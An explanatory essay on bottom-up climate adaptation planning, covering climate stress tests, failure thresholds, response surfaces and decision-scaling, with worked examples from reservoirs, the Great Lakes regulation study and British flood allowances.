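# Starting from the point of failure: bottom-up climate adaptation methods and their use for AI strategy

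## From climate projections to adaptation decisions

Climate adaptation means adjusting infrastructure, farming and public services to a changing climate. Planners have usually started with projections, which are computer simulations of the future climate, and used them to estimate the damage a place can expect and decide what to build. Some newer methods, most of them developed for water supply and flood protection, reverse this order. Planners first look for the conditions in which a plan would fail, then use projections to judge how seriously to take those conditions.

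The reasons for the reversal are easiest to see in a single decision, such as a water utility's choice of whether to enlarge a reservoir. The larger dam would stand for sixty years or more, and it would be expensive and hard to undo. The utility's engineers therefore want to know how often the existing reservoir will run short in the 2070s and 2080s, and how much the larger one would help.

### The projection chain

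The usual way to answer has six links, and the output of each one becomes the input of the next.

The first link is an emission scenario, an assumed path of greenhouse gas emissions through the century. It rests on assumptions about population, technology and politics, and is a "what if" rather than a forecast. The second is a general circulation model (GCM), which simulates how the atmosphere and oceans respond to those emissions. A GCM divides the globe into cells, often a hundred kilometres or so across, so the whole catchment above the dam may fit inside one.

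Engineers cannot use the raw output because it is coarse and can be biased. For example, a model may produce more winter rain for past decades than rain gauges recorded. The third link is therefore bias correction and downscaling. In the simplest kind of correction, if a model's past winters are a fifth too wet, analysts scale down its future winters by the same factor, assuming that the error will stay the same in a warmer climate. Downscaling then converts the coarse output into local weather, either through statistical relations between large-scale and local conditions or by running a finer regional model inside the global one.

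A hydrological model forms the fourth link. It converts rainfall and temperature into river flow, allowing for evaporation, soil moisture, snow and groundwater. The fifth, a water-system model, keeps the reservoir's accounts. In its barest form it repeats one line of arithmetic for every month of the century:

storage next month = the smaller of (capacity) and (storage now + inflow − evaporation − water released)

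Whenever storage falls too low to release what customers need, the model records a shortage. Enlarging the dam raises only the capacity term, so the engineers can simulate both reservoirs with the same river flows. The last link is the impact, measured by the share of years with shortages and the cost of those shortages.

Brown, Ghile and colleagues (2012), in *Decision scaling*, describe this as the dominant approach in water planning. Their example of good practice is a study of the Puget Sound region in the north-western United States, in which Vano and colleagues (2010) fed twenty GCM projections into hydrological models, then fed the results into models of the cities' reservoirs.

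### Ensembles and the lower bound

Vano and colleagues used twenty projections because a single one would have been arbitrary. A set of runs made for this purpose is called an ensemble. Analysts can assemble one from the models of different research centres, from many versions of one model with different internal settings, or from one version started many times from slightly different weather. Brown and colleagues cite Lopez and colleagues (2009), who tested the same water system against a collection of different centres' models and against variants of a single model, and found that the choice changed the results in important ways.

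Later steps in the chain widen the range of results further. *A framework for assessing uncertainties in climate change impacts* (Wilby and Harris, 2006) combined four GCMs, two emission scenarios, two downscaling techniques, two hydrological model structures and two sets of hydrological parameters to study the River Thames. Combining every option gives 64 chains for projecting the river's low flows by the 2080s. Wilby and Harris found that the results depended most on the climate scenarios and on the downscaling of the different GCMs. The emission scenario and the hydrological parameters mattered less, although their influence grew with time. They traced abrupt shifts in the low-flow results to summer rainfall, where the GCMs disagreed about how moisture behaves in the atmosphere. That disagreement makes it harder to plan a reservoir that has to last through dry summers.

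Stainforth, Allen and colleagues (2007) argued in *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions* that an ensemble's spread should not be read as the range within which the future will fall. They doubled the carbon dioxide in 408 versions of one GCM, and the change in winter rainfall over the Mediterranean basin ranged from a loss of 28% to a gain of 20%. Across 49 runs of a single version, differing only in their starting conditions, the eight-year average of the same rainfall still varied over a range of about 17%.

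The first of these ranges is wide, but Stainforth and colleagues called it "a lower bound on the maximum range of uncertainty". Only a fraction of the possible settings and starting conditions had been tried, so further runs should widen it. All the versions also left out the same processes, which in 2007 included the carbon cycle, atmospheric chemistry and the circulation of the stratosphere. Varying the settings cannot reveal the effect of a process that is missing from the code. Adding models from other centres helps less than one would hope, because their builders read the same textbooks and journals, collaborate with one another, and face the same limits on computing power. Agreement among these models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent models would be.

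Counting the runs inside the range is no better guide to probability. If twenty of thirty models show a drier catchment, it does not follow that the chance of a drier catchment is two in three. Stainforth and colleagues illustrate this with a cloud process that a modeller can describe either by the speed at which ice falls or by its inverse, the time the ice stays in the cloud. Evenly spaced values of the speed give one distribution of results, and evenly spaced values of the time give a completely different one, though the physics is identical.

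Weather forecasters overcome such problems by checking thousands of past forecasts against what happened. Climate modellers have no comparable record because decades pass before they can check a projection, and by then they have long since replaced the model that produced it. Their projections also concern greenhouse gas concentrations for which no detailed observations exist.

This argument has limits. Modellers have since added several of the processes that were missing in 2007, though Stainforth and colleagues expected greater realism to widen the range if anything. They had more confidence in projections of global average temperature, which simpler models support, than in projections of regional rainfall. The spread is a lower bound only if nobody has good grounds for discarding the most extreme models, and Stainforth and colleagues would discard a model whose result depends on a process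 it cannot represent. Other researchers go further and weight models by their fit with past observations to derive probabilities. Whether planners need such probabilities is still disputed.

### Regret on both sides

The utility's main problem is that the two ends of the range point to different decisions. IEMA's *Pinning down the detail*, an article from a British professional body for environmental managers, quotes the UK's 2009 projections for summer rainfall in London in the 2050s under medium emissions, which range from 43% less to 16% more. Newer projections have replaced those figures, but the old ones still show the kind of answer a planner can receive. At the dry end the reservoir may be far too small, and at the wet end it may do very well as it is. Brown and colleagues describe the same position, in which one scenario requires no action, another calls for very costly investment,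 and there are "considerable potential regrets to planning for either".

Regret here means the difference between how an option turns out and how the best available option would have turned out in the same future. Suppose, with invented figures, that the larger dam costs £200 million, and that without it a dry century would bring shortages costing £500 million. If the utility builds the dam and rain is plentiful, its regret is the £200 million it spent unnecessarily. If it doesn't build and the rivers shrink, it loses £500 million when the dam would have cost £200 million, so its regret is £300 million. Planning for the average of the projections doesn't solve the problem, because the average may describe a climate that hardly any of the models produce.

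Waiting for better science may not help either. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, noted in its Fourth Assessment Report that studies meant to reduce uncertainty do not necessarily narrow the range that impact assessors must use.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

If the utility knew the chance of a dry century, it could compare the expected cost of shortages with the price of the dam. At a chance of one in five, the expected cost is £100 million, less than the price of the dam, so the utility should leave the reservoir alone. At three in five, it is £300 million, more than the price of the dam, so the utility should build. Following a distinction Frank Knight drew in 1921, economists call this kind of situation risk, meaning that the outcome is unknown but the odds are known. Water engineers have long worked with risk, because a century of river records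 gives a fair estimate of how often a severe drought will come, as long as the climate holds steady.

The utility has no such number. One expert might say one in five and another three in five, each with a defensible model, and the two estimates lead to different decisions. This situation is called deep uncertainty, and the standard definition comes from *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study by RAND, an American policy research institute. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the models that describe how the main forces interact, the probabilities of the important variables, or the value of the possible outcomes.

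All of this applies to the reservoir. The models are in doubt because different GCMs and downscaling techniques give different river flows. The probabilities are in doubt because an ensemble does not supply them and because emissions depend on political choices not yet made. Values differ even where the facts are clear, since an angler, a farmer and a household downstream will not agree on how much a healthy river is worth compared with a full reservoir, or how much customers in 2085 should count compared with those paying the bills now. The definition does not require total ignorance, however. Hardly anyone doubts that the catchment will warm, and the uncertainty is mostly about how warming will affect rainfall.

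Lempert and colleagues argue that a policy tuned to the best available guess may fail if the guess is wrong, and that some surprise is close to certain over several decades. They propose asking which actions today will serve long-term interests across many possible futures, instead of asking what the future will bring.

### Top-down and bottom-up analysis

The six-link chain is an example of top-down analysis, which starts from emission scenarios and climate projections and carries them through a series of models to impacts and choices. Bottom-up analysis starts from the system or the plan. For the reservoir, the engineers would first define failure, then vary rainfall and temperature in their own models until the reservoir fails, and only then compare the projections with the climates that caused the failure. Brown and colleagues describe their method as an inversion of the usual process.

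After the inversion, the engineers still need the hydrological model and the water-system model, with whatever errors those contain. They no longer need the emission scenario, the GCM and the downscaling at the outset, so GCMs no longer determine which climates they examine. Brown and colleagues regard this as a gain because GCMs are poor generators of scenarios. Even a large ensemble contains few samples, and its biases may hide a plausible danger. They concede that a program that generates weather at random, though it can cover a far wider range of climates than any ensemble, typically cannot reproduce the climate's physical response to greenhouse gases, which is the great strength of a GCM.

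Brown and colleagues point out that several methods their designers called risk-based still used GCM projections as the starting point for finding risks. Under the definitions above, these methods are top-down in that respect.

"Bottom-up" has two easily confused meanings in the adaptation literature. Social scientists use it for the study of why particular people are vulnerable now. The textbook *Community Resilience to Climate Change* describes such assessments as examining the effects of today's climate variability, the underlying causes that leave some people more exposed to harm than others, and often how those people see the danger. In the reservoir's district, a researcher taking this approach would ask which households lose their water first in a drought, and whether poverty, insecure tenure or neglect by the authorities explains it. Top-down studies, in this usage, treat vulnerability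 as an end-point, calculated after the climate scenario is chosen. Their advantage is that analysts can carry them out for a whole country or the globe.

Engineers and decision analysts use "bottom-up" more narrowly, to mean an analysis of the conditions in which a system fails. *Statistical DownScaling Model*, a paper about a widely used downscaling tool, describes using scenarios to evaluate, or "stress test", adaptation measures. Such a scenario need not come from any particular climate model and can be a simple story about the weather. The methods treated here are bottom-up in the engineering sense. The social sense also matters at one point, because somebody has to decide whose shortages count as failure. Brown and colleagues therefore begin by talking to the people with a stake in the system.

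### How the methods developed

One of the two lines of work that led to the present methods began in the 1990s, when Steven Bankes, Robert Lempert and others at RAND started running policy models many thousands of times under different assumptions. Earlier analysts had run them once or twice under the most likely assumptions. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) brought this work together and tried it on global sustainable development, with RAND experts standing in for the parties to the debate. The result was robust decision making. A later RAND summary, *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013), presents it as an alternative to basing a decision on a best estimate of the future.

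The other line came from hydrology, mostly between 2010 and 2012. Prudhomme and colleagues (2010) developed a "scenario-neutral" approach to flooding in Britain. They first calculated how flood risk responds to a wide range of changes in climate, then compared the result with an ensemble of projections. Wilby and Dessai (2010), in *Robust adaptation to climate change*, proposed that planners start with measures that address the variability and change already observed, then check how well those measures would hold up in the future. Brown and colleagues followed in 2012 with decision-scaling, which they illustrated using a city's water supply.

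Guidance for practitioners soon followed. Ray and Brown (2015), in *Confronting Climate Uncertainty in Water Resources Planning and Project Design*, wrote a step-by-step procedure for the World Bank, the Decision Tree Framework, intended to direct the most effort to the projects most at risk. *Confronting uncertainty in water resources planning and project design*, a notice on the United Nations disaster-risk site PreventionWeb, calls the framework a bottom-up alternative to assessments whose quality depended on the accuracy of climate projections, and says it needs further refinement through pilot studies. By the end of that year, *Lessons Learned from Applications of a Climate Change Decision Tree* (Bonzanigo and Ray, 2015) reported on its use for water projects in Kenya and Nepal. Ray had helped design the framework, so the report is not an independent test. CCORAL, an online planning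 tool for the Caribbean, includes *Making Robust Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty*, a guide that reproduces Wilby and Dessai's scheme and warns planners that climate models cannot predict local conditions confidently enough for precise decisions.

Bottom-up methods have nonetheless been only partly adopted. Lempert (2025) writes in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that the methods experts most commonly bring to policy debates are still based on prediction. He argues that under deep uncertainty, prediction can often undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions.

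## Failure thresholds and climate stress tests

Before engineers can search for the conditions in which a plan fails, someone has to define failure. "The town runs short of water" is too loose a definition, because any reservoir will run short in a long enough drought. Engineers therefore choose a performance metric, a measured quantity for judging the system, such as the share of years in which the reservoir meets demand. They also need a failure threshold, the value of that metric beyond which the people responsible would no longer accept the plan. For the Boston area's water supply, Brown and colleagues used reliability as the metric and 95%, a general planning standard, as the threshold.

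To set a threshold, a utility can ask how bad performance would have to get before people wanted the system changed. When analysts can price everything that matters, they can use a benefit-cost ratio of one, since a project below it costs more than it returns. When they can't, as is often the case with rivers and wetlands, Brown and colleagues let stakeholders choose both the indicator and the threshold.

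Choosing the metric requires as much care as choosing the threshold. A reservoir that meets demand in 95 years out of 100 is 95% reliable, whether a shortage in the other five means a two-week ban on garden hoses or three months without water in homes. A utility that cares about the difference needs another metric, such as the size of the worst shortage.

### Tipping points and legal limits

A physical tipping point is a property of the system itself, although scientists may misjudge where it lies. A lake or ice sheet that passes one moves into a different state and may not return when the pressure eases. A failure threshold, such as a requirement that a reservoir be 95% reliable, is a line that people draw and could move. The reservoir does not change state when its reliability slips from 95.1% to 94.9%. Despite its name, the "adaptation tipping point" that some planners use is a failure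 threshold, because it marks the amount of change at which a policy stops meeting its objectives.

A legal standard differs in another way, as Lake Superior shows. The lake drains through the St Marys River, where the United States and Canada control the outflow under orders from their International Joint Commission. According to the International Upper Great Lakes Study's *Lake Superior Regulation* (2012), the commission's 1979 order kept an upper limit of 183.86 metres that dated from 1914 and lowered the minimum to 182.76 metres, close to the lowest level recorded since regulation began. The order also required that any new plan, when tested on past water supplies, be no more likely than the old plan to breach the upper limit.

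Two governments agreed on these numbers, which do not measure how much harm anyone suffers at a given level. The probability test also relies on past supplies being a fair guide. A legal limit can serve as a failure threshold if managers need to avoid breaching it above all else. But people who live on the shore may be harmed when the level is well within the limits, or unharmed when it is some way outside them.

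### Who set the limits on the Great Lakes

The commission launched the International Upper Great Lakes Study in 2007 to review the rules for releasing water from Lake Superior. Projections were little help in choosing new rules. In a foreword to Mendoza, Jeuken and colleagues (2018), *Climate Risk Informed Decision Analysis (CRIDA)*, a planning guide published by UNESCO, Will Logan recalls that the study's projections showed lake levels either rising or falling.

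The study's board therefore asked what levels people could live with. It recognised six interests: water supply, shipping, hydroelectric power, ecosystems, shoreline property, and recreational boating with tourism. A technical working group for each interest chose performance indicators. The main indicator for shipping was the average yearly change in transport costs, and for shoreline property it was the cost of maintaining protective structures. Each group then sorted water conditions into three "coping zones". Conditions in Zone A would be tolerable, those in Zone B would have unfavourable but reversible effects, and those in Zone C would have severe effects that were long-lasting or permanent.

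Strictly, then, specialists working on behalf of each interest drew the lines. This was plainest for ecosystems, where scientists who knew particular wetlands and shores set the zones by professional judgement. Their Zone C criteria usually joined a water condition to a duration:

| What the scientists wanted to protect | Conditions that put it in Zone C |
|---|---|
| Wild rice near Duluth, Minnesota | Summer peak on Lake Superior above 184.0 m for three or more years running |
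| Spawning habitat of lake sturgeon | Average June flow in the St Marys River below 1,700 cubic metres a second for five or more years running |
| Fish access to wetlands in eastern Georgian Bay | Average level from April to October below 176.0 m for four or more years running |

The wild rice criterion lies 14 centimetres above the legal maximum for the lake, and a single high summer would not meet it.

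Mackey (2011) points out in *The Ecological Evaluation of Lake Superior Regulation Plans* that the scientists needed no climate scenario or proposed plan to find these thresholds. Casey Brown had recommended this bottom-up order of work at a 2009 workshop for the study. The thresholds also seem to depend on human judgment, although Mackey, who managed the ecosystem group's project, holds that they depend only on how the plants and animals respond. People decided which species to include and at what point a change became "ecologically unacceptable", the phrase in the definition of Zone C. The evidence was also thin, because most of the group's model rested on a single year of observations and had to cover water levels that nobody had ever seen. Mackey presents the results as hypotheses and cautionary guidelines.

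The zones of different groups conflicted. The extreme high and low water levels that damaged houses, stranded boats and cut power generation were generally good for ecosystems, because coastal wetlands need periodic flooding and drying to keep shrubs and trees from taking over. People also disagreed by location. Many residents around Georgian Bay in Ontario feared losing their wetlands and wanted new structures in the St Clair River to hold back water and raise Lakes Michigan and Huron. People along much of the Lake Michigan shore feared that higher water would damage their property.

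The board first had to decide whose thresholds to count. A 1909 treaty gives precedence to domestic and sanitary uses, navigation, and power and irrigation. The board added ecosystems, shoreline property and recreation, making six interests with their own metrics. It treated the views of Indigenous peoples as an important perspective, but not as a separate interest with its own metrics. One of Indigenous peoples' continuing concerns was how much the two governments involved them in decisions at all.

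The board kept the zones separate instead of combining them into one score. It required every plan to avoid disproportionate losses to any interest or region, and its engineers developed more than a hundred candidates to compare on that basis. The plan it recommended brought modest gains. Controlling Lake Superior's outflow changes water levels only slightly, so no plan could prevent most of the problems that extreme water supplies could cause.

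### Harm that grows gradually

A threshold makes most sense where something breaks. Setting one for boating on the Great Lakes is harder because the harm grows gradually, from nothing to a great deal. As the water drops, a marina loses its usable berths a few at a time, so any line between "tolerable" and "unfavourable" would be arbitrary. The working group could count the usable berths month by month, but the board had no data on how losing them affects the amount of boating people do.

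The zone boundaries were arbitrary, and the final plans differed so little that a gap of 2.5 centimetres between two of them could put one in Zone A and the other in Zone B. Counting the months each plan spent in each zone would have made a trivial difference look like a failure. The International Upper Great Lakes Study concluded that, except for ecosystems, the zones were less useful than the continuous metrics for telling the plans apart.

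An analyst can report how performance worsens on a continuous scale, instead of reporting only passes and failures. She can also vary the threshold and check whether the decision changes. If the same dam looks best whether the town demands 93%, 95% or 97% reliability, choosing 95% does not affect the decision. If a different dam looks best at a different threshold, the disagreement about the threshold is also a disagreement about what the town should buy, and the people paying should settle it.

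Brown and colleagues offer another approach, which uses what they call a decision threshold, the point at which the best option changes. Such a threshold can exist even when harm increases gradually. Suppose each centimetre of lost depth costs a marina $2,000 a year in rent, and dredging would cost $60,000 a year. The marina should leave the lake bed alone if it loses less than 30 centimetres and dredge if it loses more. This works only if somebody can put a price on the harm, and the boating group had no such price.

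Logan suggests in his foreword that planners may find it easier to say what annual damage would be unacceptable in 2050 than what flow a rare storm will produce. The Great Lakes experience supports this only in part. The board could calculate the costs of lower water to shipping and power stations, but it did not know whether flood damage would grow steadily or ever faster once water rose above the historical range. Owners had built just above the hundred-year flood level because they thought the land was safe, and for the same reason hardly anyone had collected data on what would happen there.

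### How a stress test works

Once the metric and threshold are fixed, the engineers can run a stress test. They put a model of the system through a wide range of outside conditions, called stressors, regardless of how likely each one is. Brown and colleagues want the range to cover every remotely plausible climate. They think likelihood matters, but they consider it at a later stage.

A stress test starts with the choice of stressors, usually rainfall and temperature. In slides on the method, Brown and colleagues also list variability, seasonality and non-climate conditions such as water demand. Leaving out non-climate conditions can mislead. For a proposed hydropower scheme on the Upper Arun river in Nepal, they varied river flow, electricity prices, construction costs, the project's lifetime and the discount rate (the rate at which the analysis marks down future income). The 2,000-megawatt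 design failed when electricity sold for less than 12.5 US cents per kilowatt-hour and construction cost more than 140% of the planned figure. Climate change posed no risk to any of the designs they tested, and a test on climate alone would have missed the risks from prices and construction costs.

Next the engineers need weather for each climate they want to test. They can produce it with a weather generator, a program that creates artificial daily or monthly weather with chosen statistical properties. Multiplying the historical rainfall record by 0.9 would also represent a climate with a tenth less rain, but it would repeat the same droughts in the same order, and one record contains few severe droughts. In a common design, the generator picks at random whether each day is wet, with odds that depend on whether the day before was wet. For each wet day, it draws an amount of rain from a distribution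 fitted to records from the local gauge. The engineers can change the settings to make the climate drier, warmer or more erratic, and generate as many years as they like.

The Great Lakes study team used 109 years of estimated water supplies to generate more than 100,000 artificial years, which included far wetter and far drier spells than the historical record. The team kept seven 109-year stretches, including the ones that produced the highest and lowest lake levels. Because the artificial years had, on average, the same mean and spread as the real ones, they represented extreme chance variation in an unchanged climate. To represent a changed climate, the team added other sequences, two of them from regional climate models.

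The engineers then lay the stressor values out in a grid and run the system model in every cell. If they choose eleven changes in rainfall and seven levels of warming, the grid has 77 climates. If they also generate fifty different thirty-year sequences for each climate, so that one unusual sequence doesn't decide the result, the reservoir model runs 3,850 times. For every cell they record the metric over the whole period. Brown and colleagues use periods of at least thirty years to relate performance to climate rather than to one season's weather.

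The results form a response function, a rule that gives performance for each combination of stressors. With two stressors, such as rainfall and temperature, the function can be drawn as a response surface, which looks like a contour map with one stressor on each axis. How well the two climate variables fit the metric indicates how much performance depends on climate rather than on other factors. Engineers can later use the function in place of the hydrological and water-system models to estimate performance under hundreds of projections with very little computation.

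Finally they mark the contour where the metric equals the failure threshold. This line separates the climates in which the plan works from those in which it fails. In Brown and colleagues' test for Colorado Springs, the water supply met its standard at present demand in all the climates examined. Growth in demand moved the line, so that if the population grew to its planned limit and each person used as much water as now, either a 5% fall in precipitation or 2 °C of warming was enough to cause failure.

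### Testing Britain's flood allowance

The most direct use of a stress test is to check an existing safety margin. The UK government used to have engineers allow for a 20% increase in peak river flows to account for climate change. Prudhomme, Wilby and colleagues (2010), in *Scenario-neutral approach to climate change impact studies*, asked what that margin would protect against.

The study separated the hazard, which is the change in climate, from the vulnerability, which is the catchment's response, measured as the percentage change in peak flow. It applied a plausible range of climate changes to models of two contrasting catchments. It then took projections for the 2080s from the global models behind the IPCC's 2007 assessment and from regional model runs made for the UK's 2009 projections, and counted those under which peak flow would rise by more than 20%.

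In both catchments the allowance covered most of the projections, but some of the regional ones exceeded it. The share covered is a count of model runs and not a probability, for the reasons Stainforth and colleagues gave about ensembles. Two catchments are also too few to show how the allowance performs across the country. The study's more lasting contribution was its design, which lets an analyst plot new points on the existing surface without running the flood models again when modellers publish new projections or the government changes the planning date.

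A larger government project showed the value of this. *Regionalised impacts of climate change on flood flows*, its final report, criticises studies built on one set of scenarios because they give no insight into any other future. Researchers have to repeat such studies whenever new scenarios appear, and any policy that relies on them goes out of date at the same time. For an earlier stage of the project, Prudhomme, Crooks and Kay (2009) ran the same 4,200 patterns of climate change through models of 154 British catchments, about 647,000 combinations. Rivers that responded similarly could then share a response surface, and the team eventually distinguished nine types. In *Probabilistic impacts of climate change on flood frequency using response surfaces I*, Kay, Crooks and colleagues combined typical surfaces of this kind with the UK's probabilistic projections for England and Wales. Climate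 models helped to set the range of the 4,200 patterns, which drew partly on the IPCC's projections, but they did not affect how the rivers responded.

### A town and its river

A small invented example makes the geometry easier to follow. A town draws its water from a river. The river's average flow relative to today, f, depends on two stressors:

f = 1 + 2p − 0.05T

Here p is the fractional change in rainfall, so −0.10 means 10% less rain, and T is the warming in degrees Celsius. Under today's climate both are zero and f is 1. Each 1% change in rainfall changes the flow by 2%, because the river gets only the water that plants and soil don't absorb. Each degree of warming removes 5% of today's flow through extra evaporation.

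The formula is the town's response function. Working it out over a grid gives the response surface:

| Change in rainfall | No warming | 1 °C | 2 °C | 3 °C | 4 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10% | 1.20 | 1.15 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| +5% | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| −5% | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| −10% | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

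The town has three options. If it does nothing, supply fails when f is under 0.90. With new storage it fails when f is under 0.80, and with a plant that recycles waste water it fails when f is under 0.70. The failure line for doing nothing follows from setting f equal to its threshold and solving for p:

1 + 2p − 0.05T = 0.90

2p = −0.10 + 0.05T

p = −0.05 + 0.025T

Supply fails whenever the change in rainfall is below this line. The same steps with 0.80 and 0.70 give the other two lines.

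| Option | Fails when f is under | Failure line | Warming it withstands if rainfall stays the same | Loss of rainfall it withstands at 2 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.90 | p = −0.05 + 0.025T | 2 °C | None |
| New storage | 0.80 | p = −0.10 + 0.025T | 4 °C | 5% |
| Water recycling | 0.70 | p = −0.15 + 0.025T | 6 °C | 10% |

The lines are parallel because the options differ only in the minimum river flow they need. Their slope means that each extra degree of warming takes 2.5% more rain to offset. In a future with 3 °C of warming and 5% less rain, f is 0.75, so the town runs short if it does nothing or builds storage, and only recycling keeps it supplied. The analysis so far doesn't require an estimate of how likely that future is.

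The example also shows how much an arbitrary cut-off can affect the result. If the town accepted a flow of 0.88 instead of 0.90, the no-action line would drop by one percentage point of rainfall, and with rainfall unchanged, flow would stay acceptable up to 2.4 °C of warming instead of 2 °C. Whether this difference matters depends on how close the town is to the line.

### Which changes in climate to test

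The town's formula contains only average rainfall and average temperature, so f would not change if the yearly total stayed the same but the rain moved from summer to winter. The test would then pass a river that ran nearly dry each August, when demand is highest.

This weakness is common in published work, according to *Limitations and best practice for bottom-up climate risk assessments* (Culley, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025). Their literature review found that most bottom-up studies vary only the annual averages and seasonality of climate variables. Few vary extreme rainfall or the gap between day and night temperatures, and most don't adequately justify their choice of stressors. Culley and colleagues doubt that nearly all the systems studied, which differ widely, are most sensitive to averages. They use an agricultural case to argue that a badly chosen set of stressors can misrepresent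 the risk and lead planners to adapt in the wrong way.

Their work is a one-page conference abstract that doesn't give the number of studies reviewed or the size of the error in the farming case, but the argument doesn't depend heavily on either. If a test never varies the length of dry spells, it cannot find a failure that long dry spells cause. Similarly, in the Great Lakes zones, a test that varied only the average water level would not show the effect of three high summers in a row, which the wild rice cannot tolerate.

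To remedy this, Culley and colleagues propose that analysts run a preliminary sensitivity analysis before the main test, trying many kinds of climate change on the system to see which affect performance most. Afterwards, analysts should run ordinary top-down projections through the same system and compare the impacts. If the projections lead to damage that the response surface does not predict, the surface probably omits an important stressor. Culley's earlier doctoral thesis at the University of Adelaide (2019) addressed both problems, aiming to find a method for identifying the critical changes in climate and to work out what a scenario-neutral test needs if it is to agree with a scenario-led one. Its case studies were the Lake Como reservoir in Italy and rainfall in Adelaide.

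The first half of this remedy was already part of the procedure that Brown and colleagues published in 2012, which starts with a sensitivity analysis to find the few climate statistics that most influence the metric. They cite earlier work by Vogel and Bolognese, who showed that the reliability of many reservoirs at a given demand can be estimated from the mean inflow, its variability, and the tendency of one dry year to follow another. The fault that Culley and colleagues describe therefore lies mostly with analysts who skip the sensitivity analysis.

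Analysts have understandable reasons for skipping this step. A single two-axis chart can show results for two stressors but not three. Adding a third stressor with five values to the grid of 77 climates would raise the number of runs from 3,850 to 19,250, and many weather generators cannot realistically vary features such as the daily temperature range. The preliminary analysis is also limited, because it can rank only the changes that somebody thought to include.

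Comparison with projections offers some protection against that, since a climate model may produce a combination of changes that the analysts had not imagined. The comparison will not reveal a danger that the climate models also miss, and it makes the quality of a bottom-up test depend partly on the projections that the test was meant to set aside at first.

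## How decision-scaling uses climate projections

A stress test shows the climates in which a plan fails, but not how seriously planners should take them. Decision-scaling helps planners judge this by using climate projections at the end of the analysis. The name plays on downscaling, because Brown and colleagues argue that analysts cannot choose a suitable downscaling technique until they have modelled the decision.

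Decision-scaling has three steps. Analysts first agree with stakeholders on a performance metric and a failure threshold, and build a model of the system. They then stress-test the model across a range of climates and divide that range into "climate states", each containing the climates that favour one option. Finally, they use projections and other evidence to estimate how probable each state is relative to the others.

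In ordinary decision analysis, the analyst usually picks a few futures in advance and works out the best choice for each. Hobbs and colleagues (1997), for example, analysed a construction project on the Great Lakes using two futures, one with climate change and one without. Decision-scaling instead groups climates by the option they require. The town with three options for its water supply has three climate states: the climates in which it can do nothing, those in which it needs storage, and those in which it needs recycling. The failure lines on its response surface are the borders between these states.

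The town's engineers then have to judge whether the climates that favour one option are more or less likely than those that favour another, instead of predicting rainfall in the 2070s. Brown and colleagues expect projections to be more reliable for such broad categories than for exact values. In *Decision Scaling (DS)*, Brown, Steinschneider and colleagues compare the idea with seasonal weather forecasts, which give the chances of a wet, average or dry season because forecasters cannot credibly be more precise.

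A planner can also reach a decision when climate models disagree. One model might project 1.5 °C of warming and 4% more rain, and another 3.5 °C and 10% more rain, but the town can safely do nothing in either case.

### From expected loss to the chance of failure

Decision analysts often compare options by their expected loss, which Brown and colleagues write as

r(d) = Σ L(d, θᵢ) × Pr(θᵢ)

Here d is an option and θᵢ is one of the climate states. L(d, θᵢ) is the loss if the planner chooses d and θᵢ occurs, and Pr(θᵢ) is the probability of θᵢ. Σ means adding up the products for all the states. The best option has the smallest r.

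The formula needs a figure for every loss. When planners have a failure threshold instead, Brown and colleagues replace L with a binary loss, which is 1 if performance falls below the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an existing reservoir meets its standard in one climate state, with a probability of 0.85, and fails in the other, with a probability of 0.15. The expected loss of leaving the reservoir unchanged is 0 × 0.85 + 1 × 0.15 = 0.15, the probability of a climate in which it fails.

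A pass/fail loss lets planners see the probability of failure, which a sum of money would hide, but it treats narrow and severe failures alike. Brown and colleagues allow a continuous loss as an alternative.

### The missing record of skill

The formula still needs the probabilities. To obtain them from projections, an analyst would normally use Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in the light of new evidence:

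Pr(state | projection) ∝ Pr(projection | state) × Pr(state)

The last term is the prior, the probability the analyst assigned to the state before seeing the projection. The term before it measures the forecasting system's skill by how often the system would produce this projection if that state were coming. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the analyst scales the results to add up to 1.

How much a forecast should change the estimated chance of rain depends on the forecaster's skill. In an example with invented figures, rain falls on 30% of days, and a forecaster has predicted rain before 80% of the wet days and 20% of the dry ones. When she predicts rain, the weight for a wet day is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and the weight for a dry day is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the chance of rain is 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. If she had predicted rain before half the wet days and half the dry ones,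 her forecast would leave the chance at 30%.

Climate modellers have no such records. Simulations of the past century are only a partial substitute because, as Brown and colleagues point out, greenhouse gases have had little time to change average climate. Without a measure of skill, modellers cannot use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability.

They therefore estimate Pr(θᵢ) directly from a large ensemble, using only variables and scales for which the models have shown some skill in simulating the past. They call the result a subjective probability, meaning a considered degree of belief rather than a measured frequency. In the simplest version, every model run counts equally, so the probability of a climate state is the share of runs that fall inside it.

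### Boston's reservoirs

Brown and colleagues illustrated the method with a simplified version of the Quabbin and Wachusett reservoirs, which supply metropolitan Boston. They set demand at 300 million gallons a day, the system's estimated safe yield, although actual demand had fallen well below that. They also chose the 95% reliability threshold arbitrarily. For these reasons, they warned against taking the results as a forecast of Boston's water supply.

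They generated 50,000 years of artificial net inflow (water entering the reservoirs minus evaporation) and split it into fifty-year periods. They calculated reliability for each period and compared it with various statistics of the inflow. Average annual inflow alone explained almost all the differences in reliability, with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. The reservoirs are large enough to carry water over from one year to the next, so changes in the timing of flow within a year don't affect their reliability.

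This let the team build a response function with only two inputs, average temperature and average precipitation. Reliability barely changed over much of the range, but it fell steeply where strong warming came with little extra precipitation. The team then used the function to calculate reliability under 39 projections for each quarter of the century.

In every period, median reliability was well above 95%, and the estimated probability of falling below 95% was under 15%. Brown and colleagues concluded that the projections gave no reason for immediate action. All 39 projections assumed the same emission scenario. This matters more for the later periods, because emission scenarios have relatively little influence on projections before 2050.

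The results also count against the common shortcut of picking the most extreme projections in an ensemble and assuming that everything else lies between them. The reservoirs stayed reliable under the projections with the most warming, but some projections with moderately high warming and little extra precipitation brought reliability close to the threshold or below it.

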